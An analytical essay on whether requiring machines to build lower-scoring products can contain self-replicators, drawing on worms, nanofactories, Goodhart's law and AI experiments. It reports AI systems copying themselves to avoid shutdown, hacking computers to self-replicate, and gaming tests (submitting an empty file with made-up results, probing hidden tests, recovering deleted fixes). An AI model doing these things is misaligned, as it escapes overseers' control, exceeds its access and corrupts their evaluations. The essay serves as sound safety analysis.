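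Alexander's AGIs all start above level ω, because any AGI that can follow the earlier examples knows that P<sub>ω</sub> is in the set and must therefore have a higher level. So the theorem proves that their lineages end but doesn't give a number of generations. A lineage doesn't have to end with a weak machine, since its last member is still an AGI. The theorem doesn't stop that AGI from building any number of other machines, including AGIs that it can't vouch for.

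A high-level builder can also keep improving its products without breaking the rule, because the rule compares each product only with its builder. Alexander imagines a master agent that designs sub-agents forever, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If levels are whole numbers, this can't continue, because the sub-agents' levels would eventually reach or pass the master's. If levels are ordinals, a builder at level ω can make products at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever.

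### Two parents, and products that work better

Alexander points out a loophole. Suppose two AGIs, X and X′, write Y together, and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other. Neither knows all of Y's code, so neither can carry out the second step of the proof. Yet if they trust each other, both can trust Y, which then need not rank below either of them.

If, however, a single AGI, X<sub>0</sub>, created both X and X′ and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y would rank below X<sub>0</sub> by the same reasoning. A builder that can work out what its products will do therefore can't avoid this result just by making two of them and having them keep secrets from each other. Y could still rank above both X and X′, and its rank isn't limited in this way if X and X′ have separate origins.

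Because of the loophole, Alexander suggests that people who want AGIs to flourish should create many kinds, so that they can collaborate on new ones, while people worried about losing control should limit the variety. If there were only one AGI in the world, the theorem would constrain how far it could reproduce. The 2019 paper took the theorem as evidence against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The 2020 paper is more cautious because of the loophole.

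Even more importantly, Alexander concedes that Y may run faster than X and do better in real-time environments. Y may even be too fast for X to simulate in practice, but this doesn't affect the proof because X never has to run the simulation. Alexander also accepts that descendants may at first seem more practical and better at solving problems than their ancestors, while their knowledge declines. Alexander compares this to a mathematical game about a hydra, which seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies in the end.

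The problem for people living near the machines is the abilities that grow from builder to product, even as the rank falls. An AGI that is slightly worse than its builder at naming large ordinals but a thousand times faster would hardly count as lower-level to them.

### Which measures fall, and whether danger falls with them

| Measure | When it must fall | When it need not |
|---|---|---|
| Complication (von Neumann) | Probably, when the builder is below the threshold | When the builder can copy its own tape |
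| Generation rank (Kabamba and colleagues) | When the builder has less than full rank | When a full-rank builder makes another full-rank machine |
| Ordinal level (Alexander) | When a lone truthful builder knows its product's code and truthfulness | When builders share the work, or can't vouch for the product |

Only generation rank and Alexander's ordinal level come with a proof, and neither proof covers the obvious dangerous case, a machine that copies itself. The proof for generation rank leaves out the factory in the workshop because the factory has full rank. Alexander's proof leaves out an AGI that prints its own code because the AGI can't know that the copy is truthful.

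Generation rank tracks the danger of endless proliferation if the certifier checks whether a machine has full rank instead of reading off the number. It does not track any other harm. For example, a weapon that builds nothing has rank 0 in the original workshop, the same as the arm. Rank also does not limit how many machines each builder makes.

Alexander's measure is further from what a certifier needs. Alexander does not claim it is the one true measure of intelligence, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. An AGI could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals. A product with a lower ordinal than its builder can still be faster, have more access to materials and be better at particular tasks.

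None of these theorems shows that a product must be less capable in practice than its builder. If a certifier wants M to measure practical capability, somebody will have to enforce the drop from builder to product.

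## Measures of level, and dangerous replicators that score low on them

A certifier who enforces the drop in level first has to choose M, the measure of level. That choice determines whether the second premise of the descent argument holds, that a machine with a low score poses little danger. The premise matters even though the lower-level rule forbids a replicator to copy itself whatever its score, because a replicator may not obey the rule once it is out in the world. The certifier can check the score beforehand, but if some replicators score low, a builder can get one approved.

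### Counting parts

The simplest measure is the number of parts. The engineer Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, suggests counting a machine's solid pieces, perhaps giving more weight to those with complicated shapes. Chirikjian also notes that gears assembled into a transmission can do something that loose gears can't, so the sum of the parts may understate the complexity of the whole. Counting the energy or the number of operations needed to make the machine would include the work of assembly. But these figures describe how hard a machine is to make, and a machine that is easy to make can be very good at spreading.

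The biologist Sol Spiegelman showed this with molecules in the 1960s. His group took the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and put it in a test tube with raw materials and replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. They moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube, let the copying continue, and repeated the transfer. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, after 74 rounds the RNA had lost all three of its genes and kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises.

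Reviews agree that the RNA lost most of its length but give different figures. *Viruses and Evolution* says that it shrank from 4,217 nucleotides (the units of RNA) to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* describes a drop from 3,300 to 470. Liu's section of *Protein engineering* adds that the shortened molecule propagated 15 times faster than its ancestor.

The RNA became simpler without anyone intending it. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* explains that the enzyme copies short sequences faster than long ones, so shortened mutants took over, whatever they had lost, as long as the enzyme could still copy them.

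If M were length, a lineage could shrink from 4,217 nucleotides to 218 in up to 3,999 steps, obeying the lower-level rule at every step and becoming much better at multiplying. The descent argument would still apply, since the lineage would have to stop once its molecules couldn't get any shorter and still be copied, but by then the fastest copiers would already have taken over.

Measuring length can also miss a change. When Spiegelman's group added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying, the RNA became more resistant to it after 25 rounds. The RNA had acquired three point mutations, each of which swaps one nucleotide for another and leaves the length the same.

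Spiegelman's RNA was harmless, and strictly speaking, it did not copy itself. The enzyme copied it, and the copying would have stopped if the experimenters had stopped supplying the enzyme. The RNA could be so short because the complicated part of the work took place elsewhere.

### A worm of 376 bytes

Computer worms, programs that spread from one computer to another without help, can be short for the same reason. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its length as 376 bytes, shorter than this paragraph. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm then slowed down because it clogged the networks it was using, but it still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers in about ten minutes.

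Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. It carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone interfered with elections and led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Many sites began to block the traffic within an hour, which reduced the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm.

Code Red, a worm of 2001, was about 4,000 bytes long, and the number of machines it infected doubled about every 37 minutes. Nimda, another worm, was about 60,000 bytes. If M were length, a program the size of Nimda could release one the size of Code Red, which could release one the size of Slammer, and all of them would comply with the lower-level rule. Slammer spread quickly partly because it was small enough to fit in a single message that needed no reply. Stuart Staniford, one of the researchers who analysed Slammer, had thought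 of Code Red as small. He told IT World Canada that he had suffered "a little failure of the imagination" about how short a worm could be.

A worm's length is not a good guide to the harm it can do. Code Red was longer than Slammer, yet it infected over 359,000 machines, probably several times as many as Slammer did.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the list of every design

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a machine's description, avoids some of the arbitrariness of counting parts. It still depends on which computer runs the program, but switching between universal computers, which can simulate one another, changes it by at most a constant. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) points out that a string's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can simply contain the string and print it. Slammer's complexity is therefore not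 much more than 376 bytes, regardless of how much damage it does to the internet.

High scores are just as misleading. A long string of coin tosses has no pattern that would shorten its description, so it scores about as high as a string of its length can. A heap of scrap, described piece by piece, could score higher than a working robot. A machine could even raise the limit on what it may build by filling its own memory with random digits.

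A more serious problem is that a very simple builder can produce designs of any complexity. Consider a program that lists every string of 0s and 1s in order of length:

0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001, …

The program needs only a few lines of code. If we connect it to a universal constructor that treats each string as an instruction tape, the constructor will eventually build every machine it can build, provided it abandons tapes that never finish and works on several at once. Most of the strings will be nonsense, but the list includes the design of the program and constructor themselves, and designs far more complex than either.

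The listing program doesn't contradict the limit on how far complexity can rise from a builder and its tape to a single product. Getting one particular design from the list requires specifying its position, which for a typical design takes about as many digits to write down as the design itself. The program doesn't need those digits because it doesn't single out any one design.

In practice, listing is hopeless. There are about 10<sup>905</sup> strings of the same length as Slammer, and no physical computer could get through them. But the program could be changed to test each design and stop at the first one that passes. If the test takes only a few lines to write, the whole program is still short. Its output then has low Kolmogorov complexity too, however intricate it looks, because "the first design on the list that passes this test" is a complete description of it. A capable designer would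 search in a much better way than going down a list. (See "How choosing designs by a metric separates score from danger".)

### Logical depth

Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, objects to Kolmogorov complexity because random strings score so high on it, and prefers a measure he calls *logical depth*. Roughly, an object is deep if producing it from a near-minimal description takes a lot of computation. More exactly, an object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be shortened by at least *s* bits. Any quick explanation of a deep object therefore contains at least *s* bits of unnecessary assumptions.

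A random string is shallow because the shortest program for it just prints it, which is quick. A string of a million zeros is also shallow. A DNA molecule is deep because it contains evidence of a long evolutionary history.

Depth would appeal to a certifier because of Bennett's "slow growth law", which states that a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. A shallow builder with shallow materials therefore can't make something deep quickly, except by luck.

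Copying adds little depth. Bennett imagines a flask of sterile nutrient solution. Adding a single bacterium greatly increases the depth of the contents, but the depth barely changes as the bacterium multiplies and fills the flask. Depth therefore distinguishes a flask with one bacterium from a sterile flask, but not from a flask with a billion, and the second difference matters more if the bacteria are dangerous.

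Depth also concerns an object's past, whereas danger concerns its future. A microscopic fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution, so it can be deep, but it doesn't do anything. Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if it makes a computer start a long computation that eventually ends. An ambitious object can be shallow or even random, because it contains no evidence that anyone has already done the computation. The listing program is ambitious if we tell it to stop at some large length. Its few lines score low on both Kolmogorov complexity and depth, and neither measure gives the certifier any hint of how much it will produce. (Whether anyone could establish these scores for a given machine belongs to "Whether a certifier can work out what a design will eventually build".)

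### How much of the work a replicator does

Chirikjian's *degree of self-replication* at least measures something about replication. It is a ratio:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system / complexity of its parts.

When a replicator's parts vary, Chirikjian recommends calculating its degree by dividing its complexity by that of its most complicated part. If we measure complexity by counting pieces, a 500-piece robot that assembles its copies from 50-piece modules has a degree of 10. A bacterium builds itself from simple molecules, so its degree might be in the millions. Existing robots that copy themselves by joining ready-made modules, each with its own motors and microprocessor, might score in the tens or hundreds.

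The robots in the NASA team's example, each complete except for a fuse, have a degree barely above 1, near the bottom of this scale. Slammer, the fastest worm in history when it appeared, also has a degree barely above 1 if we count an infected server as the copy and an uninfected server as the part.

A low degree means the machine relies on somebody else to make its complicated parts. This is reassuring only if somebody can withhold them. Chirikjian is interested in robots that would build factories in space, and suggests sending them light "vitamin" components, such as computers and lasers, that they can't make themselves. This would save effort and prevent the robots from replicating without limit. But Slammer's parts were already connected to the internet, so nobody could have withheld them in time.

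### Two nanofactories

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* describes a case in which the more capable of two machines is the one that can't copy itself. Both are imaginary nanofactories, which would build products out of molecules or other tiny components:

- Factory 1 takes in canisters of acetylene, makes small building blocks called nanoblocks, and assembles these into products.
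- Factory 2 takes in cassettes of nanoblocks that are already finished and only does the assembly.

Factory 2 performs perhaps 10% of the functions of factory 1. It is also much easier to design out of nanoblocks, and if it is made of them it can copy itself, since it can assemble anything made of nanoblocks. Factory 1 can build factory 2 but can't copy itself. Its early stages are hardwired to make nanoblocks, and a version that could also build those stages might need 100 times as much machinery.

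Suppose that factory 1 has 100 functions and factory 2 has 10. Whether the lower-level rule allows factory 1 to build factory 2 depends on M:

| Choice of M | Factory 1 | Factory 2 | May factory 1 build factory 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| Range of products | Same | Same | No |
| Generation rank | Full | Full | No |
| Can it copy itself? (no = 0, yes = 1) | 0 | 1 | No |

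The number of functions is the most natural of the four measures of a machine's level, and the only one under which the rule allows the replicator. A builder that can't replicate can then release a product that can, because the product scores only a tenth as high. The rule still forbids factory 2 to make another factory 2, but preventing replication now depends on whether factory 2 complies.

### Small AI systems that copy themselves

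With AI systems, the certifier could use scores on general tests of ability, which seems more promising because copying a system onto a new computer takes planning and some skill with computers. Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems and compared each one's success rate with its model's average score on LiveBench, a public set of tests. Their results partly support using such scores. No system succeeded unless its model scored above 39, and the correlation between score and success rate was 0.694. The correlations were about the same for the language and coding parts of LiveBench.

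A correlation of 0.694 means that general ability accounts for about half of the variation in success, so some models can succeed much more or less often than their general ability would suggest. A model with 32 billion parameters matched the 70% success rate of one with 123 billion. A model with 14 billion, which can run on a personal computer, succeeded 30% of the time.

An earlier experiment had similar results. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested whether two AI systems could replicate themselves, giving each ten trials. The one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded five times, and the one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded nine times. Both models ranked well below the leading commercial models of the time. On one coding benchmark, they were on average more than ten places behind o1 and Gemini 1.0, which OpenAI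 and Google had rated as posing little risk of self-replication.

The conditions were easy. The researchers told the systems to replicate and, in the larger experiment, supplied the credentials for the target device. A system in the outside world would first have to get a computer, keep it running and avoid notice.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests some of these other skills separately. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts at 11 simplified tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded in more than 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access. The institute thought the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. In a separate summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*,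 it warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

Pan and colleagues' small models completed the copying stage, while the institute's much stronger models struggled with it. The tasks were different, so the results don't directly conflict. Pan and colleagues also argue that earlier tests of this kind failed to draw out what the models could do. Either way, certifiers could reach very different views depending on which set of tests they relied on.

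Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether models would try to replicate on their own. The institute had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts, but Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere without being told to.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, made the task harder by not giving the systems access to the target. To succeed, a system had to break into another computer and leave a working copy there. These are the results for models whose files anyone can download, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

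| Model | Parameters | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The smallest model did best. Each model had fewer than 50 runs, so chance could explain the gap between the smallest and the largest, which also belonged to an older generation and used different software to carry out its commands. Still, a certifier who used the number of parameters as M would have ranked them in the wrong order. In a separate demonstration, the smallest model and its copies spread to three more computers in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

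The researchers also tested commercial models. Since these can't copy themselves, their task was to install Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36.

This is very close to the case of the two nanofactories. Claude Opus 4.6 is like factory 1 because it can't make another Claude but can install a weaker model that can copy itself. If M is general ability, the lower-level rule allows the installation. The Beijing red line might also allow it if the weaker model is weak enough not to count as "similar", but it would forbid that model's ability to replicate.

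The main objection to the experiment is that the targets were too easy, since each had a single, simple weakness and no further defences. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. That seems a fair reason to doubt that the success rates predict what would happen outside the test. But it does little to show that general ability is a good measure of danger, because a low-scoring system would still need only one badly defended computer to start replicating.

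### Whether replication is the right thing to worry about

Foresight Institute concludes instead from the nanofactories that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse. If a hostile government got one of each factory, factory 1 would do far more to help it develop its own nanotechnology, even though only factory 2 can replicate. If that is right, a certifier who worries mainly about replicators would focus on factory 2 when factory 1 poses the greater risk.

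Experts reacted similarly to the 2026 experiment, telling Live Science in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that they were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate known kinds of attack than about AI getting out of control by itself. Some companies have also given replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has removed replication from the list of abilities that trigger a particular set of stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

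The argument about the hostile government is convincing for deliberate misuse, but less so for accidents. Factory 2 is safe from running wild because it needs cassettes of nanoblocks, which people have to make and sell. Foresight Institute's example assumes that the user of either factory has to buy its supplies, but Slammer spread without any purchased supplies. How much replication adds to the danger depends on how easily the machine can get its materials, so it makes more sense to consider the two together than to ignore replication.

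### Whether one number could rank machines by danger

If people could easily get nanoblocks, factory 2 would be worse for runaway replication, but factory 1 would still be worse in the hands of a hostile government. A single score has to rank one above the other or declare a tie, which requires deciding how much weight to give each danger. The certifier could choose the weights, but reasonable people would choose different ones, and they couldn't tell from the machines' design who was right.

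If everyone agreed on a rate and defined M as the total harm a machine could be expected to cause, a low score would mean little danger by definition. But M would then depend on the machine's circumstances as well as the machine itself. Microsoft released a fix for the weakness Slammer exploited about six months before the worm appeared. If every affected user had installed it, the same 376 bytes would have infected nothing, so no score calculated only from those bytes could be right in both situations.

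Von Neumann seems to have seen part of the problem. In a remark that Freitas and Merkle quote, he said that by complexity he meant how involved an object's "purposive operations" are, not the object itself. This definition is closer to what a certifier needs, but an object's operations also depend on its surroundings.

Freitas and Merkle describe replicators along many separate dimensions rather than with one number. Nine of these concern control alone, including complexity, whether the machine carries its own instructions, how far people take part in its replication, and whether an outside signal can shut it down. Two machines with identical bodies could differ on the last three. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems, similarly sets levels for replication and persistence specifically, so a system's general ability doesn't determine its score.

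A certifier could use several measures at once. It might require a product to score lower than its builder on the first measure and no higher on the others, one of which would be whether the machine can copy itself. The descent argument would still work, because scores on the first measure could fall only a finite number of times. Factory 1, which can't replicate, could no longer build factory 2, which can. However, each extra measure also rules out useful products. If speed were one of them, a factory could not build a car.

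## How choosing designs by a metric separates score from danger

Suppose that, among the machines people have built so far, those that score low on the certifier's measure, M, have mostly been harmless, and those that score high have caused most of the trouble. Nobody designed those machines to score low, but under the lower-level rule, builders will aim for low scores. A builder that can compare thousands of designs may find some that pass for reasons not seen in any earlier machine.

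### Satisfying the letter of a specification

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to learn to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking.

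The arm's learning algorithm worked properly, but the specification was faulty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and produce something close to the intended result, while a very good one may find the loophole. A specification that has worked for years can therefore fail when the designer gets better. The same ingenuity leads to welcome surprises, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that no expert expected. A certifier can't tell from a low score whether a strange design is a welcome surprise or exploits a loophole.

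### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from error in the measure. Choosing designs for their extreme scores also selects for extreme errors. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get some tall players who are no good. If a certifier picks the lowest-scoring of a hundred mining robots, that robot will probably be safer than average, but by less than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. This form of Goodhart is the easiest to correct, because a certifier who knows how noisy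 the test is can discount the score.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes designs into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Among ordinary computer programs, shorter ones usually do less, but the Slammer worm spread faster partly because it was so short. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply.

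In *causal* Goodhart, changing the score does not change the thing it used to indicate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers written by a language model. Longer answers might tend to be better because they contain more information, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Similarly, a builder could replace fifty simple parts of a robot with one complicated part. The part count falls by 49, but the robot can still do everything it did before.

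In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody else with different goals exploits the metric. A builder that wants to release a replicator can search the low-scoring designs for one that replicates and submit only that. Incentives can have a similar effect. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. A certifier who paid builders for every replicator they dismantled would give them a reason to build replicators.

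### How far a search can separate the two

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that across all possible designs, M and danger each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Suppose also that their correlation is 0.8, a little higher than the 0.694 that Pan and colleagues found between general ability and replication. The builder scores 0 on M, and the machine it builds must score −1.

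Among designs with a score of *m*, danger has a mean of 0.8*m* and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>) = 0.6. A random passing design therefore has an expected danger of −0.8, which is what the certifier was hoping for. (The figure is −0.8 and not −1 because of regressional Goodhart.)

Now suppose that the builder generates N passing designs and submits the most dangerous one. Its expected danger is

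−0.8 + 0.6*z*<sub>N</sub>,

where *z*<sub>N</sub> is the expected value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.86 for a million. The most dangerous of 1,000 passing designs therefore has an expected danger of about +1.1, and the most dangerous of a million about +2.1. A danger of +1.1 exceeds that of about 87% of all designs, and +2.1 exceeds about 98%. Both products score −1, exactly as the certifier required.

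A better measure helps, but it has to be much better:

| Correlation of M with danger | Random passing design | Most dangerous of 1,000 | Most dangerous of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | −0.7 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| 0.80 | −0.8 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| 0.95 | −0.95 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| 0.99 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The certifier could also require a lower score. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit would have to be about −3.6 for the most dangerous of a million passing designs to be no more dangerous than average. Fewer than one design in 7,000 scores that low, so that limit would also exclude nearly every useful design.

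These figures describe the worst case, in which the builder seeks danger, or something perfectly correlated with it, and can tell which designs have the most. A builder that chooses among passing designs for reasons unrelated to danger gets −0.8 on average, however many it looks at. Even in the worst case, the rule reduces danger somewhat. Without it, a builder could choose the most dangerous of 1,000 designs, whatever their scores, and reach about +3.2, or about +4.9 with a million designs.

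The model may be too optimistic because it uses normal distributions, which have thin tails, so going from a thousand designs to a million adds only about 1 to the danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful, and find that long tails favour Goodhart's law. Danger from machines that spread by themselves could well have a long tail, since one string of 376 bytes put cash machines out of action, while most strings of that length do nothing.

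### When a measure leaves something out

The model assumes a particular statistical relationship between M and danger. Without assuming such a relationship, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a measure omits some of the things people care about.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's set-up, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it can't fall. A robot maximises a measure that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and rises continuously with each of those. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise one the measure includes.

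This is not always a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. A further theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit:

- For every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states with a utility of at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

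Under these conditions, for any level of utility we name, the robot will eventually bring people down to that level or below it.

For example, let *x* be a factory's output and *y* the ease of shutting it down. People value *x* + *y*, and limited resources require that *e*<sup>*x*</sup> + *e*<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 2. At first both are 0, which gives the highest possible total. A robot that maximises output alone will lower *y* as far as it can, even though *x* can never exceed about 0.69. The total ends at about −9.3 if *y* can fall to −10, but at about −0.17, a slight loss, if *y* can fall only to −0.5.

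The lower-level rule is a little different, because a builder only has to get M below a limit and has no reason to lower it further. The theorem is relevant to whatever the builder does maximise. If that is output, any safety feature that affects neither output nor M is at risk as soon as it uses any resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the harm. The robot can leave the omitted attributes as they were. Alternatively, people can keep revising the measure, provided that the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. But adding the missing attributes may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework and finds conditions under which some measures are catastrophic even though they include every attribute that people care about.

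### When a measure can't be misused at all

A certifier might want the stronger guarantee that no improvement on M could make things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when such a guarantee is possible. They call a measure and a true goal *hackable* if, for some two policies (ways for an agent to behave), the measure ranks one strictly higher and the true goal ranks the other strictly higher. Otherwise, the measure and goal are *unhackable*.

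Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally. If the robot gets one point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the measure is unhackable, because gaining points never means leaving more rooms dirty. If it gets a point only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, so the measure is hackable.

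The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They give opposite answers depending on which policies the agent can choose from:

- If the policies include an open set, meaning roughly that the agent can vary its behaviour continuously in every direction, a measure and goal are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.
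- If there are finitely many policies and at least two differ in how often they visit states and take actions there, every goal has an unhackable measure that is neither constant nor identical in its ranking.

In the cleaning robot example, the measure was safe with a fixed list of options, but it is no longer safe once the options vary continuously. Suppose the robot can also decide by chance whether to clean each day. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day earns one point a day and cleans two rooms. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on 60% of days, and nothing on the others, earns an average of 1.2 points a day but cleans an average of only 1.2 rooms. The measure therefore ranks the worse option higher.

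The theorems are about behaviour and rewards, so they apply to designs and scores only by analogy. Still, they suggest that a certifier who chooses from a short catalogue of designs has a much easier job than one who must score anything a builder can adjust by small amounts.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts a measure as hackable even if its only mistake is to undervalue some excellent policy that the agent would never find. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a measure that correlates with the true goal under some reference policy. As restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), its definition counts the measure as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true goal than the reference policy. This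 is closer to what a certifier needs to know, because people can tolerate a measure that makes a few mistakes but not one that leaves them worse off than before.

### AI systems that exploit their tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes experiments that were not expected to capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to manipulate the measure used to score them. Recent models do exploit weaknesses in tests, though how often varies greatly by model and task.

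In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or through shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a predictive model. It read the program that checked submissions and saw that it never loaded the trained model, so it submitted an empty file along with made-up results, which passed all the automated checks.

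Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether coding models would look for answers even when none were available, using 20 hard problems from large software projects. Gui removed later versions of the code, which would have contained the solutions, and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, first from the project's history and then sometimes from the rest of the computer. Attempts were rare on easier problems. Gui's count may be too high because it includes behaviour that could be ordinary investigation, such as listing the installed software, but that is a poor explanation for searching a project's raw storage for a deleted fix.

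A result from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, shows what such behaviour does to a score. In June 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model can complete half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

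| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

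Suppose that M were the time horizon and that a builder scored 50 hours. The lower-level rule would allow it to release GPT-5.6 Sol if the certifier counted cheating as failure, but not if the certifier discarded the attempts or counted them as successes. METR's usual method makes sense for measuring honest ability. For the rule it has an awkward consequence, because a product that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a lower score and passes more easily. This can happen without any attempt to score low. (Deliberate underperformance belongs to "Products that score below their real ability when tested".)

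### Whether the builder needs a motive

A search for designs can produce a dangerous machine even when nobody aimed the search at danger. Most machines may not want anything dangerous, and so wouldn't search for dangerous designs, which is a good reason not to treat the worst case as typical.

Blind search needs the least: variation among designs, a test that removes some of them, and something that favours dangerous survivors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria with small programs that copied themselves and mutated. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. This is close to the lower-level rule,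 with copying rate as M, except that a mutant could equal its parent.

Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions, but the programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and eliminating any program as soon as it copied faster than its ancestors. The programs evolved to evade the test without any awareness of it, because those that happened to pass left more copies.

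Blind search can just as easily produce a design that exploits its surroundings. Skalse and colleagues mention a circuit, designed by an evolutionary program, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. A count of the circuit's parts would have left out the computers it relied on.

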